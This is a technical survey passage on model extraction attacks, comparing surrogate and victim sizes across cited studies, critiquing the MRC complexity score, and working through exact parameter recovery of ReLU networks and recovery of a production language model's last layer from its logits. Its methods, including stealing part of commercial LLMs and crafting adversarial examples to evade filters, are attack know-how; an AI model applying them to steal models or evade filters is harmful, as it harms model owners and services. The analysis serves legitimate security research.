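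The opposite case is a small network that is very hard to copy, such as one that computes a pseudorandom function. This function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Suppose the copier knows the whole design except for a 128-bit key. There are 2^128 possible functions, so the family's VC dimension is at most 128, which is tiny. In principle, the copier also needs few queries. Each yes-or-no answer rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 answers almost certainly leave only the right one. The approximation error is zero and the estimation error is nearly zero. The difficulty is entirely in the optimisation, because nobody knows a practical way to search for the key.

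Neural networks can compute functions that are hard to learn from queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of moderate size and a certain fixed depth, even approximately and with a free choice of queries. The proof assumes that one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard. The result depends on depth, because *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives an efficient method for networks with a single hidden layer. A copier who sees only random examples has a harder task. Daniely and Vardi (2021) showed in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, under another cryptographic assumption, that learning is already hard when the number of hidden units grows arbitrarily slowly with the input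 size.

These theorems give someone selling an image classifier little assurance that it can't be copied. The owner obtained the classifier by training on examples, so ordinary training can evidently find a function about as accurate. An engineer would have to deliberately build a network that hides a cryptographic key.

In the third case, the surrogate is small and pretrained, while the victim is large and trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 attack was a mild example, since the pretrained surrogate had about 11 million parameters, roughly half as many as the victim. The surrogate was still more accurate. Pretraining had reduced its estimation error, and probably its optimisation error too, without enlarging the set of functions it could represent.

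Pretraining on ImageNet helps less with fidelity, since ImageNet holds no information about this victim's mistakes. A copier might also freeze the pretrained layers and train only the last one, which has 5,130 parameters in a ResNet-18 with ten classes. That would cut the estimation error further, but it would raise the approximation error if the victim's mistakes depend on features the frozen layers don't compute. Neither pretraining nor freezing changes the total parameter count, so the count doesn't reflect these effects.

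### Model Recovery Complexity

An owner would like a score for the trained model itself instead of its architecture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, propose one called Model Recovery Complexity, or MRC. It rests on the neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates a very wide network by a function linear in its weights. If θ₀ are the weights before training and θ those after, then

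f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for x changes with each weight. The kernel compares two inputs by taking the dot product of their gradients, and the matrix Θ holds this comparison for every pair of training inputs.

Zhang and colleagues consider a very strong copier, who has the victim's architecture, initial weights and training inputs, and sees full probabilities. In the linear approximation, each query reveals the victim's weight change Δ = θ − θ₀ in the direction of that input's gradient. The surrogate learns PΔ, the projection of Δ onto all the directions queried so far. With enough queries PΔ approaches Δ and the copy is perfect. The score is

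MRC = (Δf)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (Δf) = Δᵀ P Δ

where Δf is the change that training made to the victim's outputs. A higher MRC raises their upper bound on the disagreement between victim and surrogate.

The paper describes MRC as the "distance" between the victim's weight change and the surrogate's, so a small value would mean the model is easy to copy. That description doesn't match the formula, because ΔᵀPΔ is the squared length of the projection PΔ. Suppose Δ = (3, 4) and the queries have revealed only the first direction. Then PΔ = (3, 0), MRC is 9, and the remaining squared distance is 16. Once the queries reveal both directions, MRC rises to 25 and the distance falls to zero. MRC is better read as a measure of how far the weights have to move to produce the victim's outputs, which is a reasonable measure of complexity.

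To test it, they trained 16 architectures from four families on each of five datasets and copied each victim with a surrogate of the same architecture. They then used a small comparison network to predict which of two victims would be copied more faithfully, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time.

| Pairs compared | Victim's accuracy alone | MRC alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
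| Same family | 53.7% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| Different families | 89.8% | 55.4% | 93.0% |
| All | 85.0% | 70.4% | 89.6% |

MRC ranks models within the same family well, for example a ResNet-20 against a ResNet-44, but across families it is barely better than chance. There, the victim's accuracy provides nearly all the predictive power. The same-family result is also less certain than it looks, because the test had only 54 comparisons. When the copier saw only hard labels, MRC's score on same-family pairs fell to 68.5%.

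The linear approximation is the most likely weak point. In theory, Θ stays constant during training and always has an inverse, but neither is true in networks of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute Θ after training, on 400 inputs, and raise its smallest eigenvalues until most of the matrices can be inverted. These choices affect the results. Among the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation between MRC and fidelity ranged from +0.2 to −0.995 depending on which inputs they picked.

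A deeper problem is that a linearised network has fixed features, as Jiao and colleagues note, whereas a real one can change its features as it learns. Linearising also makes training much easier, which removes the large optimisation error that Stanton and colleagues found. In the linear theory, a copier who knows the victim's initial weights has an advantage. But when Stanton and colleagues gave a student its teacher's initial weights, the two agreed on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random weights. And since every surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had its victim's architecture, an owner can't use MRC to find out whether a smaller surrogate would have done as well.

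## Whether the copy must be as large as the original

For ordinary image classifiers, the surrogate doesn't have to be as large as the victim. In one close comparison, a surrogate with half the victim's parameters came within 0.1 percentage points of a full-size surrogate's fidelity, and it often did better when there were few queries. The usual advice to copiers has nevertheless been to match or exceed the victim's complexity, for plausible reasons.

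The argument that the copy must be as large as the original assumes that a victim model with more parameters computes a more complicated function. A surrogate with too little capacity can't represent that function, however many answers it trains on, so it must disagree with the victim somewhere. Extra capacity only adds computing time. If all of this is right, a copier who doesn't know the victim's size should use the largest surrogate they can train, and someone who can't train a large surrogate can't steal a large model.

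Each step can fail. The victim may have far more parameters than its function needs. A small surrogate that cannot match the victim everywhere may still match it on the inputs the copier cares about. And a large surrogate may fit a few thousand answers perfectly but fail to match the victim on new inputs.

### Early experiments with matched architectures

In an early test, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) trained victims with one to five layers on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and attacked each one with surrogates of one to five layers. All the networks started from random weights. The copier began with some real digits and altered them over seven rounds to make new queries, much as in Papernot's attack. Over ten runs of each combination, surrogates with fewer layers than the victim agreed with it significantly less than surrogates of the same depth. Some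 agreed less than they had before the synthetic queries. Using a surrogate at least as deep as the victim almost always helped.

Juuti and colleagues explain this with the VC dimension, since a classifier with a lower dimension can't perfectly reproduce one with a higher dimension. But the copier in this test had the much weaker requirement of matching the victim only on digits. Their "complexity" also doesn't rise consistently with size. The networks with one to five layers have 7,851, 159,011, 1,090,171, 486,011 and 488,571 parameters, respectively. A three-layer surrogate of a five-layer victim therefore had more than twice the victim's parameters, yet agreed with it less than a five-layer surrogate did. The experiment shows that architecture matters but can't establish an effect of parameter count.

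The results for adversarial examples were different. When surrogate and victim both had two layers, 64.6% of the altered digits that the copier made using the surrogate also fooled the victim. With a surrogate of any other depth, shallower or deeper, that rate was 61% to 76% lower. Across the whole experiment, 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs did worse than the matched pair, two of them by less than 1%. Someone who wants to evade a filter therefore seems to need a surrogate built like the filter, and using a bigger surrogate of another design doesn't make up for the mismatch.

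Each of these surrogates used the victim's learning rate and number of training passes. Some of the mismatched surrogates may have performed worse because these settings suited a different network. Elsewhere in the same paper, the altered digits transferred better when the copier chose the settings by testing on held-back data.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Public Data*, found that agreement between surrogate and victim could fall when the surrogate was either smaller or larger than the victim. They built networks with two (small), three (medium) and four (large) blocks of layers, and used each as victim and as surrogate on four image collections. The copier sent the victim ImageNet pictures and saw only hard labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a small surrogate agreed with the small victim on 87.2% of test pictures, a medium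 one on 80.2% and a large one on 75.3%. On traffic signs, a small surrogate agreed with the large victim on 81.0% and a medium one on 86.5%. A surrogate of the same size as the victim gave the highest agreement for nine of the twelve victims.

They conjecture that this happens because surrogates that are too simple underfit (they can't fit even the answers they train on), while those that are too complex overfit (they fit those answers but don't generalise). Measuring how well the surrogates agree with the original on the training queries would test this.

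Some of the results fit neither account. The large Fashion-MNIST victim agreed with its small surrogate on 79.8% of pictures, with the medium one on 73.4% and with the large one on 84.0%. If lack of capacity were the problem, the medium surrogate should have beaten the small one. Chance differences between training runs may well be several points here, and if so, some of the nine wins for matching sizes are luck too. The queries were also all ImageNet pictures, so the surrogates had to extrapolate to shirts and shoes, and two networks of the same design may extrapolate in similar ways.

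### One victim and many surrogates

Two later studies each tried six surrogate architectures against a single CIFAR-10 victim. In both, the copier trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, and sends these pictures to the victim as queries.

In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) attacked a ResNet-18 with 93.8% accuracy. Their generator learned from photographs in ten unrelated classes, such as plates and castles. Surrogate accuracy was 84.5% for GoogleNet, 83.4% for ResNet-18, 79.4% for AlexNet, 78.9% for VGG-19, 74.6% for VGG-11 and 62.6% for a half-size AlexNet. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that deeper surrogates are better.

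Within a family, the larger or deeper network was more accurate, by a wide margin in the case of AlexNet. This pattern did not hold across families. VGG-19, which has 19 layers, was less accurate than AlexNet, which has eight. GoogleNet was the most accurate, although it usually has fewer parameters than ResNet-18. The comparison reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show which surrogate copied the original most faithfully.

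Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) do report fidelity in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*. The victim model was a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million parameters and 93.0% accuracy. It returned probabilities, and the copier sent it 20 million generated pictures.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 87.5% | 89.2% |
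| WideResNet-32 | 7.4 million | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 million | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| VGG-16BN | 134.3 million | 78.9% | 77.2% |

Liu and colleagues say that performance generally rises with the number of parameters. The surrogates VGG-16BN and WideResNet-32 are exceptions. The paper lists DenseNet-121 as an exception instead of WideResNet-32, but DenseNet-121 fits the trend, while WideResNet-32 did worse than a network a third of its size. VGG-16BN was the worst copy despite having six times the victim's parameters, so its problem can hardly have been a lack of capacity.

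The two ResNets are the most useful pair to compare because they belong to the same family. Nearly doubling the parameters raised fidelity by 0.1 points in this attack, and by 0.3 and 0.7 points in two older attacks that the study repeated. MobileNetV2, at about a ninth of the victim's size, scored roughly four points lower than the full-size surrogate, a loss that a copier who wants a cheap product might accept.

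### The same surrogates at five query budgets

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues ran many attacks, including the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier, against three victim models. One was SimpleNet, a plain convolutional network with about 5 million parameters and 91.8% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, which are about four times as large. The ResNet-34 from the earlier attack started from random weights and reached 93.6% accuracy, and the other started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.1%.

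They attacked every victim in 180 configurations, which combined three surrogates, three sources of queries, five budgets and four ways of choosing the queries. The surrogates were a SimpleNet that started from random weights, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 that both started from ImageNet weights. The copier saw only hard labels. With randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images as queries, these were the surrogates' fidelities to the pretrained ResNet-34:

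| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.2% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| 5,000 | 71.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.3% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| 20,000 | 85.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| 45,000 | 90.3% | 95.4% | 96.8% |

The poor results in SimpleNet's column may be due to its lack of pretraining rather than its small size. It was the only surrogate that hadn't learned from ImageNet, and the study has no pretrained SimpleNet or ResNet surrogate without pretraining to compare it with. SimpleNet trails ResNet-18 by about 35 points at 1,000 queries but by only 5 at 45,000, as one would expect if the main problem was the missing pretraining, which matters most when there is little data to learn from.

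Even if the remaining five points are due to the architecture, they may have nothing to do with the victim's size. SimpleNet reached 91.8% accuracy when trained on true labels as a victim, and between 90.1% and 90.5% as a surrogate with the full budget, whichever victim it copied. As a surrogate, it seems to have been close to the best it could do on CIFAR-10 under this kind of training.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 make a fairer comparison, because both were pretrained and ResNet-18 has about half as many parameters. With randomly chosen queries, the study's tables allow 45 comparisons of their fidelity, across three victims, three query sources and five budgets. At 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 had higher fidelity in seven of nine comparisons, once by almost four points. At 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 had higher fidelity in all nine, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. So the claim that extra capacity does no harm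 fails when queries are scarce, probably because the larger network has higher estimation error.

Contrary to the usual rule, Oliynyk and colleagues say a copier should choose a surrogate to suit the data they have, not the victim, and use a larger one only if they have more or harder data. They judge difficulty by the gap between held-back and real test scores described earlier, and count the CINIC-10 photographs as harder than CIFAR-10 and the generated pictures as easier.

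The nine-to-nothing result at 45,000 queries supports the part of the rule about the amount of data, but the part about hardness has weaker support. ResNet-34 won 11 of 15 comparisons on the hard CINIC-10 photographs, which fits the rule, but it won seven of 15 on both CIFAR-10 and the easier generated pictures. The victim also seems to have mattered, contrary to the rule. ResNet-34 won 11 of 15 comparisons against the pretrained victim and seven of 15 against each of the others. These differences are small, and the tables don't include the spread between runs, so I would trust only the effect of the query budget.

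The choice of queries mattered more than the surrogate's size. Active learning picks queries according to what the surrogate has learned so far, in this case pictures that lie near its decision boundary and differ from each other. With 10,000 generated pictures, active learning raised a ResNet-18's fidelity to the from-scratch ResNet-34 from 73.4% to 78.6%. A ResNet-34 surrogate with randomly chosen queries reached only 74.9%.

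### Why accurate victims are easier to copy

The same study is evidence against the claim that larger victims are harder to copy. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the ResNet-34 surrogate was least faithful to the smallest victim, SimpleNet, at 92.0% fidelity, compared with 93.5% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 96.8% for the pretrained one. The two ResNet-34 victims have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the 3.3-point difference in fidelity.

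Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the difference to the victim's accuracy. They separated the test images each victim got right from those it got wrong, and measured how often a surrogate of the same architecture gave the same answer as the victim.

| Victim | Agreement when the victim is right | Agreement when the victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 98.4% | 21.1% |
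| ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.2% | 51.4% |

Surrogates reproduce nearly all of the victim's right answers and at most about half of its wrong ones, so fidelity rises when the victim is right more often. According to the fidelity formula, fidelity would have risen from 93.5% to 96.2% if the from-scratch ResNet-34 had been as accurate as the pretrained one and the two rates of agreement had stayed the same. Accuracy therefore explains 2.7 points of the 3.3-point difference in fidelity.

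An accurate victim is therefore easier to copy only in a limited sense, since any good classifier would agree with it more often.

A surrogate's fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues call that accuracy a limit on fidelity. This happens whenever the victim's mistakes that the surrogate repeats outnumber the victim's right answers that it misses. In one of their own results, the ResNet-34 surrogate had 91.95% fidelity to a SimpleNet that was 91.76% accurate. On the 10,000 test images, the surrogate repeated 160 of the victim's mistakes and missed 141 of its right answers.

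An excess of nineteen images could be chance, but Liu and colleagues report a much larger one. Their surrogate agreed with a classifier of celebrity photographs on 85.3% of test pictures, although the classifier itself was 76.9% accurate. The surrogate was trained on probabilities from 20 million queries, so the apparent limit may just reflect how much a copy can learn from 45,000 hard labels.

An attacker who wants to exploit the victim's mistakes might want the surrogate that repeats the most of them. The victim here, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, made 639 mistakes on the test. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the SimpleNet surrogate repeated 307 of them, the ResNet-18 191 and the ResNet-34 135. SimpleNet was the smallest surrogate and had the lowest overall fidelity, yet it repeated the most mistakes. It was also the least accurate, with 955 errors of its own compared with the ResNet-34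 surrogate's 333, and a model that makes more errors will repeat more of the victim's by coincidence. A comparison with the control described earlier, a surrogate of another victim, would show how much of the overlap is coincidence, but the study doesn't report one.

It also does not settle whether smaller surrogates are worse for making adversarial examples. Oliynyk and colleagues measured transferability, but only 0% to 16% of their altered images fooled the victim, and they suspect that the alterations were too slight. The finding of Juuti and colleagues about matched architectures has therefore still not been properly checked on larger networks.

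### Starting weights and image resolution

Pretraining affects how quickly a surrogate learns, and fidelity also seems to depend on whether the surrogate and victim started in the same way. With 45,000 generated pictures, the from-scratch SimpleNet surrogate reached 68.3% fidelity to the from-scratch ResNet-34 but only 51.0% to the pretrained one, even though the pretrained victim was more accurate and should have been easier to match. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that copying works best when the surrogate is trained the same way as the victim.

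Atli and colleagues found that copying worked less well when the victim was smaller than the surrogate and had been trained from scratch. Their surrogates all started from ImageNet weights, and the copier queried the victim with ImageNet pictures. In the traffic-sign attack described earlier, where victim and surrogate were both pretrained ResNet-34s, the surrogate reached 94.8% accuracy. The same kind of surrogate reached only 54.5% when it copied a five-layer network that the owner had trained from scratch to 91.5%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 88.2% when the victim was a pretrained ResNet-34 and 61.4% when it was a nine-layer network trained from scratch.

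A large surrogate does not guarantee a good copy. A 34-layer surrogate has plenty of capacity to imitate five layers, but the shallow victims were not the easiest to copy. Using VGG16, another large pretrained network, as the surrogate raised the two poor results by only two or three points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the shallow victims also had different architectures and lower accuracy, and the owner trained them with a different optimiser. The off-topic queries probably also made the shallow victims harder to copy. A pretrained victim learned its features from ImageNet, so it is likely to respond to ImageNet pictures in an orderly way, while a network trained only on traffic signs may give almost arbitrary answers to a picture of a dog. With on-topic queries, a pretrained ResNet-34 copied the from-scratch SimpleNet without this difficulty.

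Image resolution is another possible explanation. For their pretrained networks, Atli and colleagues enlarged the traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224. The shallow victims presumably took them at the original size, so victim and surrogate would have worked at different resolutions. A 2024 result indicates that matching the victim's input resolution matters by itself. One reason could be that when a victim shrinks its inputs, it bases its answers on less detail than the surrogate sees in training. Another could be that a network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so after a sevenfold enlargement, a filter that covered a whole wheel covers only a small part of its rim.

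### Changing only the surrogate's shape

In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) varied the surrogate's width and depth but kept the rest of its design the same. In split federated learning, several participants train a network together, with each participant holding the first layers and a central server holding the rest. A dishonest participant who wants to copy the server's layers receives only gradients, not predictions. These gradients show how the training loss would change with each number the participant sends.

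Li and colleagues attacked a VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 whose last five layers were on the server. They tried surrogates for these layers that had the same shape, half or double the width, or one layer more or fewer. In their most successful attack, fidelity stayed between 93.9% and 94.8% for all five shapes. They conclude that the architecture makes little difference for most of their attacks.

That attack is a poor test of the question, though, because it doesn't use the server's gradients. The copier already has the first layers and trains the missing ones on 1,000 correctly labelled images. The three attacks that had none of the original training images relied on gradients and were more sensitive to the surrogate's shape. In one of them, the copier used gradients to train a picture generator, and fidelity fell from 82.7% with the original shape to 67.6% at half the width and 76.1% at double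 the width. In another, the copier trained the surrogate to reproduce the victim's gradients. Fidelity was 69.6% with the original shape and below 19% with each of the others. These included a wider and a deeper one, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures.

### Graph models

A graph model takes in a network of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and makes predictions about the items or their links. In 2025, researchers copied a graph model with 128 million parameters using surrogate models with 0.95 million to 11 million. The largest surrogate had less than a tenth of the original's parameters, and the smallest had less than a hundredth.

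Such ratios are evidence against a rule that the copy must have as many parameters as the original. Size may still matter, because the ratios do not show how much fidelity a surrogate with 128 million parameters would have added.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would use surrogates from one family that differ only in width, from far below the victim's size to far above it. They would all start from random weights or all from pretraining on the same images, and they would train on the same queries, at the same resolution, with the same kind of label. The researchers would tune the learning rate and the length of training separately for each size, since settings that suit one network can hurt another. They would also repeat every run several times, because many of the differences in these studies are smaller than a point.

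Experiments should vary the query budget, as the CIFAR-10 study did, because the best surrogate size at 1,000 queries may not be the best at 45,000. They should also compare each surrogate with an identical network trained on the true labels. If a small surrogate and its comparison network fall short by the same amount, the task is too hard for that network, and the victim's size does not explain the shortfall.

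Varying the victim's size is harder, because larger victims are often also more accurate. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a small network and distilling it into a much larger one until the two give the same answer on almost every input. If copying these two victims took equally large surrogates and equally many queries, the victim's parameter count would not be what makes a model hard to copy.

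## Recovering parameters exactly, where the original's size sets the cost

A copier can also try to solve for the victim's parameters instead of training a surrogate to imitate it. A complete solution has the victim's architecture and gives the same output on every input, so the copier can't choose the copy's size. The victim's size matters directly because each parameter is an unknown that the copier has to determine from the victim's answers.

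### Logistic regression with two inputs

The simplest case is the equation-solving attack on logistic regression described earlier, where a model with d features has d + 1 unknown parameters. Suppose a model has two features, with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −0.5, and constant β = −1. The copier knows none of these three parameters and sends the model three inputs.

| Input | Probability p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What follows |
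|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 |

The copier now has the whole model and can check it with a fourth query, (1, 1), for which the victim should return 0.6225. The first three queries could have used any inputs that don't lie on one straight line. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the same calculation gives β = −0.99, w₁ = 1.99 and w₂ = −0.52. Errors of this size hardly matter in a model with one layer, but they are a serious problem in deeper ones.

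Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests that ends at a leaf holding the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead identified each leaf by the probability it returns, which depends on the training examples that reached it. The copier can then search for the inputs at which the answer moves from one leaf to another. Copying one credit-risk tree took 1,150 queries.

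### How a ReLU network reveals its neurons

A ReLU unit, or neuron, is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. The network's output is a linear function of its input until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. Jagielski and colleagues used these changes in slope to recover networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to deeper networks in 2020.

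Take a neuron with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, whose output the network multiplies by 3. It switches wherever 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0, for example at the input (1, 1). To measure the bend at an input x, the copier takes a small step δ in both directions and computes

H = f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

Everything linear cancels, so H is zero where there is no bend. At (1, 1), if no other neuron switches nearby, H = 3·|2δ₁ − δ₂|. A step of 0.1 in x₁ gives 0.6 and a step of 0.1 in x₂ gives 0.3, so the first weight is twice the second in absolute value. A step of 0.1 in both gives 0.3. It would give 0.9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite and their ratio is 2 to −1. The neuron's input is zero at (1, 1), where it switches, so if the weights are scaled to 2 and −1, its constant is −1.

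Cryptographers call these ratios the neuron's signature. The outputs reveal neither the neuron's scale nor the order of the neurons, so *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the goal as an equivalent network instead of the original list of numbers. The neuron's sign does matter, but the bend doesn't reveal it. The bend looks the same whether the weights are (2, −1) or (−2, 1), that is, whichever side of the line the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the two versions differ only by a linear term, which other parts of the network could have supplied.

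For deeper networks, the copier works layer by layer. Once the first layer is known, the copier can calculate what the second layer receives. But a first-layer neuron that is off passes on a zero, which hides the second layer's weight on it. Each bend therefore gives only part of a second-layer neuron's signature. The copier has to find more of that neuron's bends, with different first-layer neurons switched on, until it has seen every weight at least once.

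### Width and depth

According to Foerster and colleagues, the 2020 attack recovered a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters from about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. A network with three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters took about 228,000 queries, or 200 per parameter.

The main obstacle at that point was computing time. The 2020 method searched through combinations of signs, and a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ of them. Foerster and colleagues timed it at about three minutes for a layer of 20 neurons and estimated two months for a layer of 30.

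In 2023 Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced the search with a method whose running time grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the layer's size. At a bend, the copier pushes the neuron slightly in each direction and compares how much the output changes. The change is usually larger on the side where the neuron switches on. Other active neurons can mask this, so the copier repeats the test at many bends and takes a majority vote. The method took under seven seconds on the layer of 30 neurons. It also recovered the signs of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, though they assumed the copier already had the signatures.

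That assumption made the real bottleneck easy to miss. When Foerster and colleagues combined both steps in one program, finding the signatures took nearly all of the time. They cut the number of votes per neuron from 200 to 15, since further votes rarely changed the outcome. This made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster, but in nine of their ten comparisons the whole attack became at most 1.2 times faster. For the few neurons whose signs stay doubtful, they propose trying to recover the next layer with every combination of signs, because one wrong sign makes that recovery fail. They found at most ten such neurons, which gives at most 1,024 combinations. With all their changes, a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, took 98 minutes to recover instead of at least 150.

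Their measurements below show how the effort of recovering the second layer depends on width. All the networks have two hidden layers and were trained on handwritten digits.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Parameters in the second layer | Queries | Time to find signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 50,000 | 13 seconds |
| 16 | 272 | 192,000 | 19 seconds |
| 32 | 1,056 | 770,000 | 98 seconds |
| 64 | 4,096 | 3,050,000 | 496 seconds |

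Doubling the width roughly quadruples both the parameters and the queries, so the number of queries per parameter stays near 700. Recovering the 64-neuron layer alone took almost 70 times as many queries as the copier in the earlier CIFAR-10 attack used to imitate a network of 21 million parameters. At 700 queries per parameter, recovering that network's parameters exactly would take about 15 billion queries, and its depth would probably push the number much higher.

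Depth is the harder problem. Recovering a second layer with 16 neurons and 272 parameters took 19 seconds in a network with two hidden layers, but recovering a third layer of the same size took 19 hours in a network with three. In a network with eight hidden layers, the program had found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth. Parameter count is therefore a decent guide to recovery time only when layers sit at the same depth.

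The results also depend a lot on luck. Two networks with 64 neurons per layer, trained the same way from different random starts, took 496 and 4,650 seconds. In four runs against the second layer of one network with three hidden layers, three took over 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong, while the fourth took 54 seconds and got them all right. Networks trained on real images were also harder to solve than those trained on random data, which earlier researchers had used. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to neurons that rarely switch on, since the copier struggles to find inputs that trigger them.

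### Progress and limits up to 2026

Exact recovery may still be possible when the victim returns only labels. The copier can look for inputs where the victim's two highest-scoring classes tie. These inputs form a boundary made of flat pieces that bends where a neuron switches, so it carries the same information about signatures. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) describes an early attack of this kind that needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential running time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work reduced the running time to polynomial and recovered some deeper layers. For copiers who see the raw scores, researchers have extended the attack end to end to deep fully connected networks and have recovered convolutional networks in the style of the image classifier VGG layer by layer.

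Liu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the copier knows a convolutional victim's architecture. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weight vector is zero everywhere else. The size of the non-zero patch gives the filter size, and the smallest distance between patches gives the filter's step. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested. One with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Working out its architecture added no queries, because it used a subset of those needed to recover the parameters.

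*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as limited to relatively small or simple networks, typically ones that compute with 64-bit numbers and whose layers don't get wider. The attacks don't apply to the paper's own test networks, which are larger, use 16-bit numbers and have layers that do get wider. Precision matters because the pushes used to find a neuron's sign typically change the output by about a billionth, according to Foerster and colleagues. A 16-bit number has only three or four significant digits, so rounding would usually wipe out such a change.

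Depth also remains a barrier, even for a copier with access to the victim's internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their program the victim's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. On their largest artificial network, it recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the units were ReLUs. It recovered between 51 and 57 when they were Leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. This fits the explanation that silent neurons make deep layers hard to observe.

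An owner therefore can't conclude from "polynomial time" that an attacker could recover a large commercial model in practice. The largest fully recovered network for which Foerster and colleagues give figures had a single hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, about 1/200 as many as the ResNet-34 in the CIFAR-10 attack.

### The last layer of a language model

A linear part of a much larger model can be easy to recover. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the model's hidden width. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives one logit for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). The logits are therefore always linear combinations of the h columns of W, and because the vocabulary is usually many times larger than h, they can't vary freely.

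Consider a model with width 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, state (1, 2) | Logit for prompt B, state (3, 1) | Logit for prompt C, state (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The copier sees only the last three columns. Column C is exactly twice column A minus column B, so it adds no new direction, and any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at 2, which is the hidden width. The copier needs more prompts than the width because a table's rank can't exceed its number of columns. Real answers contain rounding errors, so the columns are never exactly dependent. The copier therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which measures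 how much the answers vary in each independent direction. It gives h large values, where h is the hidden width, followed by a sharp drop.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to commercial services in *Stealing part of a production language model*. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a last layer of width 1,024 has about 51 million parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the largest ReLU network above. Even at that size, a single linear layer is much easier to solve for than a few hundred parameters beneath several layers of ReLUs.

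The attack recovered W only up to a change of coordinates. In the example, columns A and B already span everything the model can output, but the copier can't tell whether the true hidden states were (1, 2) and (3, 1) or some other pair. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W with WG and multiplying the hidden states by G⁻¹ gives the same logits. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* narrows this down. Many models rescale the hidden state so that it lies on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. For a model of width h, this extra step uses h(h + 1)/2 + h + 1 answers, or about 526,000 for a width of 1,024, so the number of answers needed grows with the square of the width.

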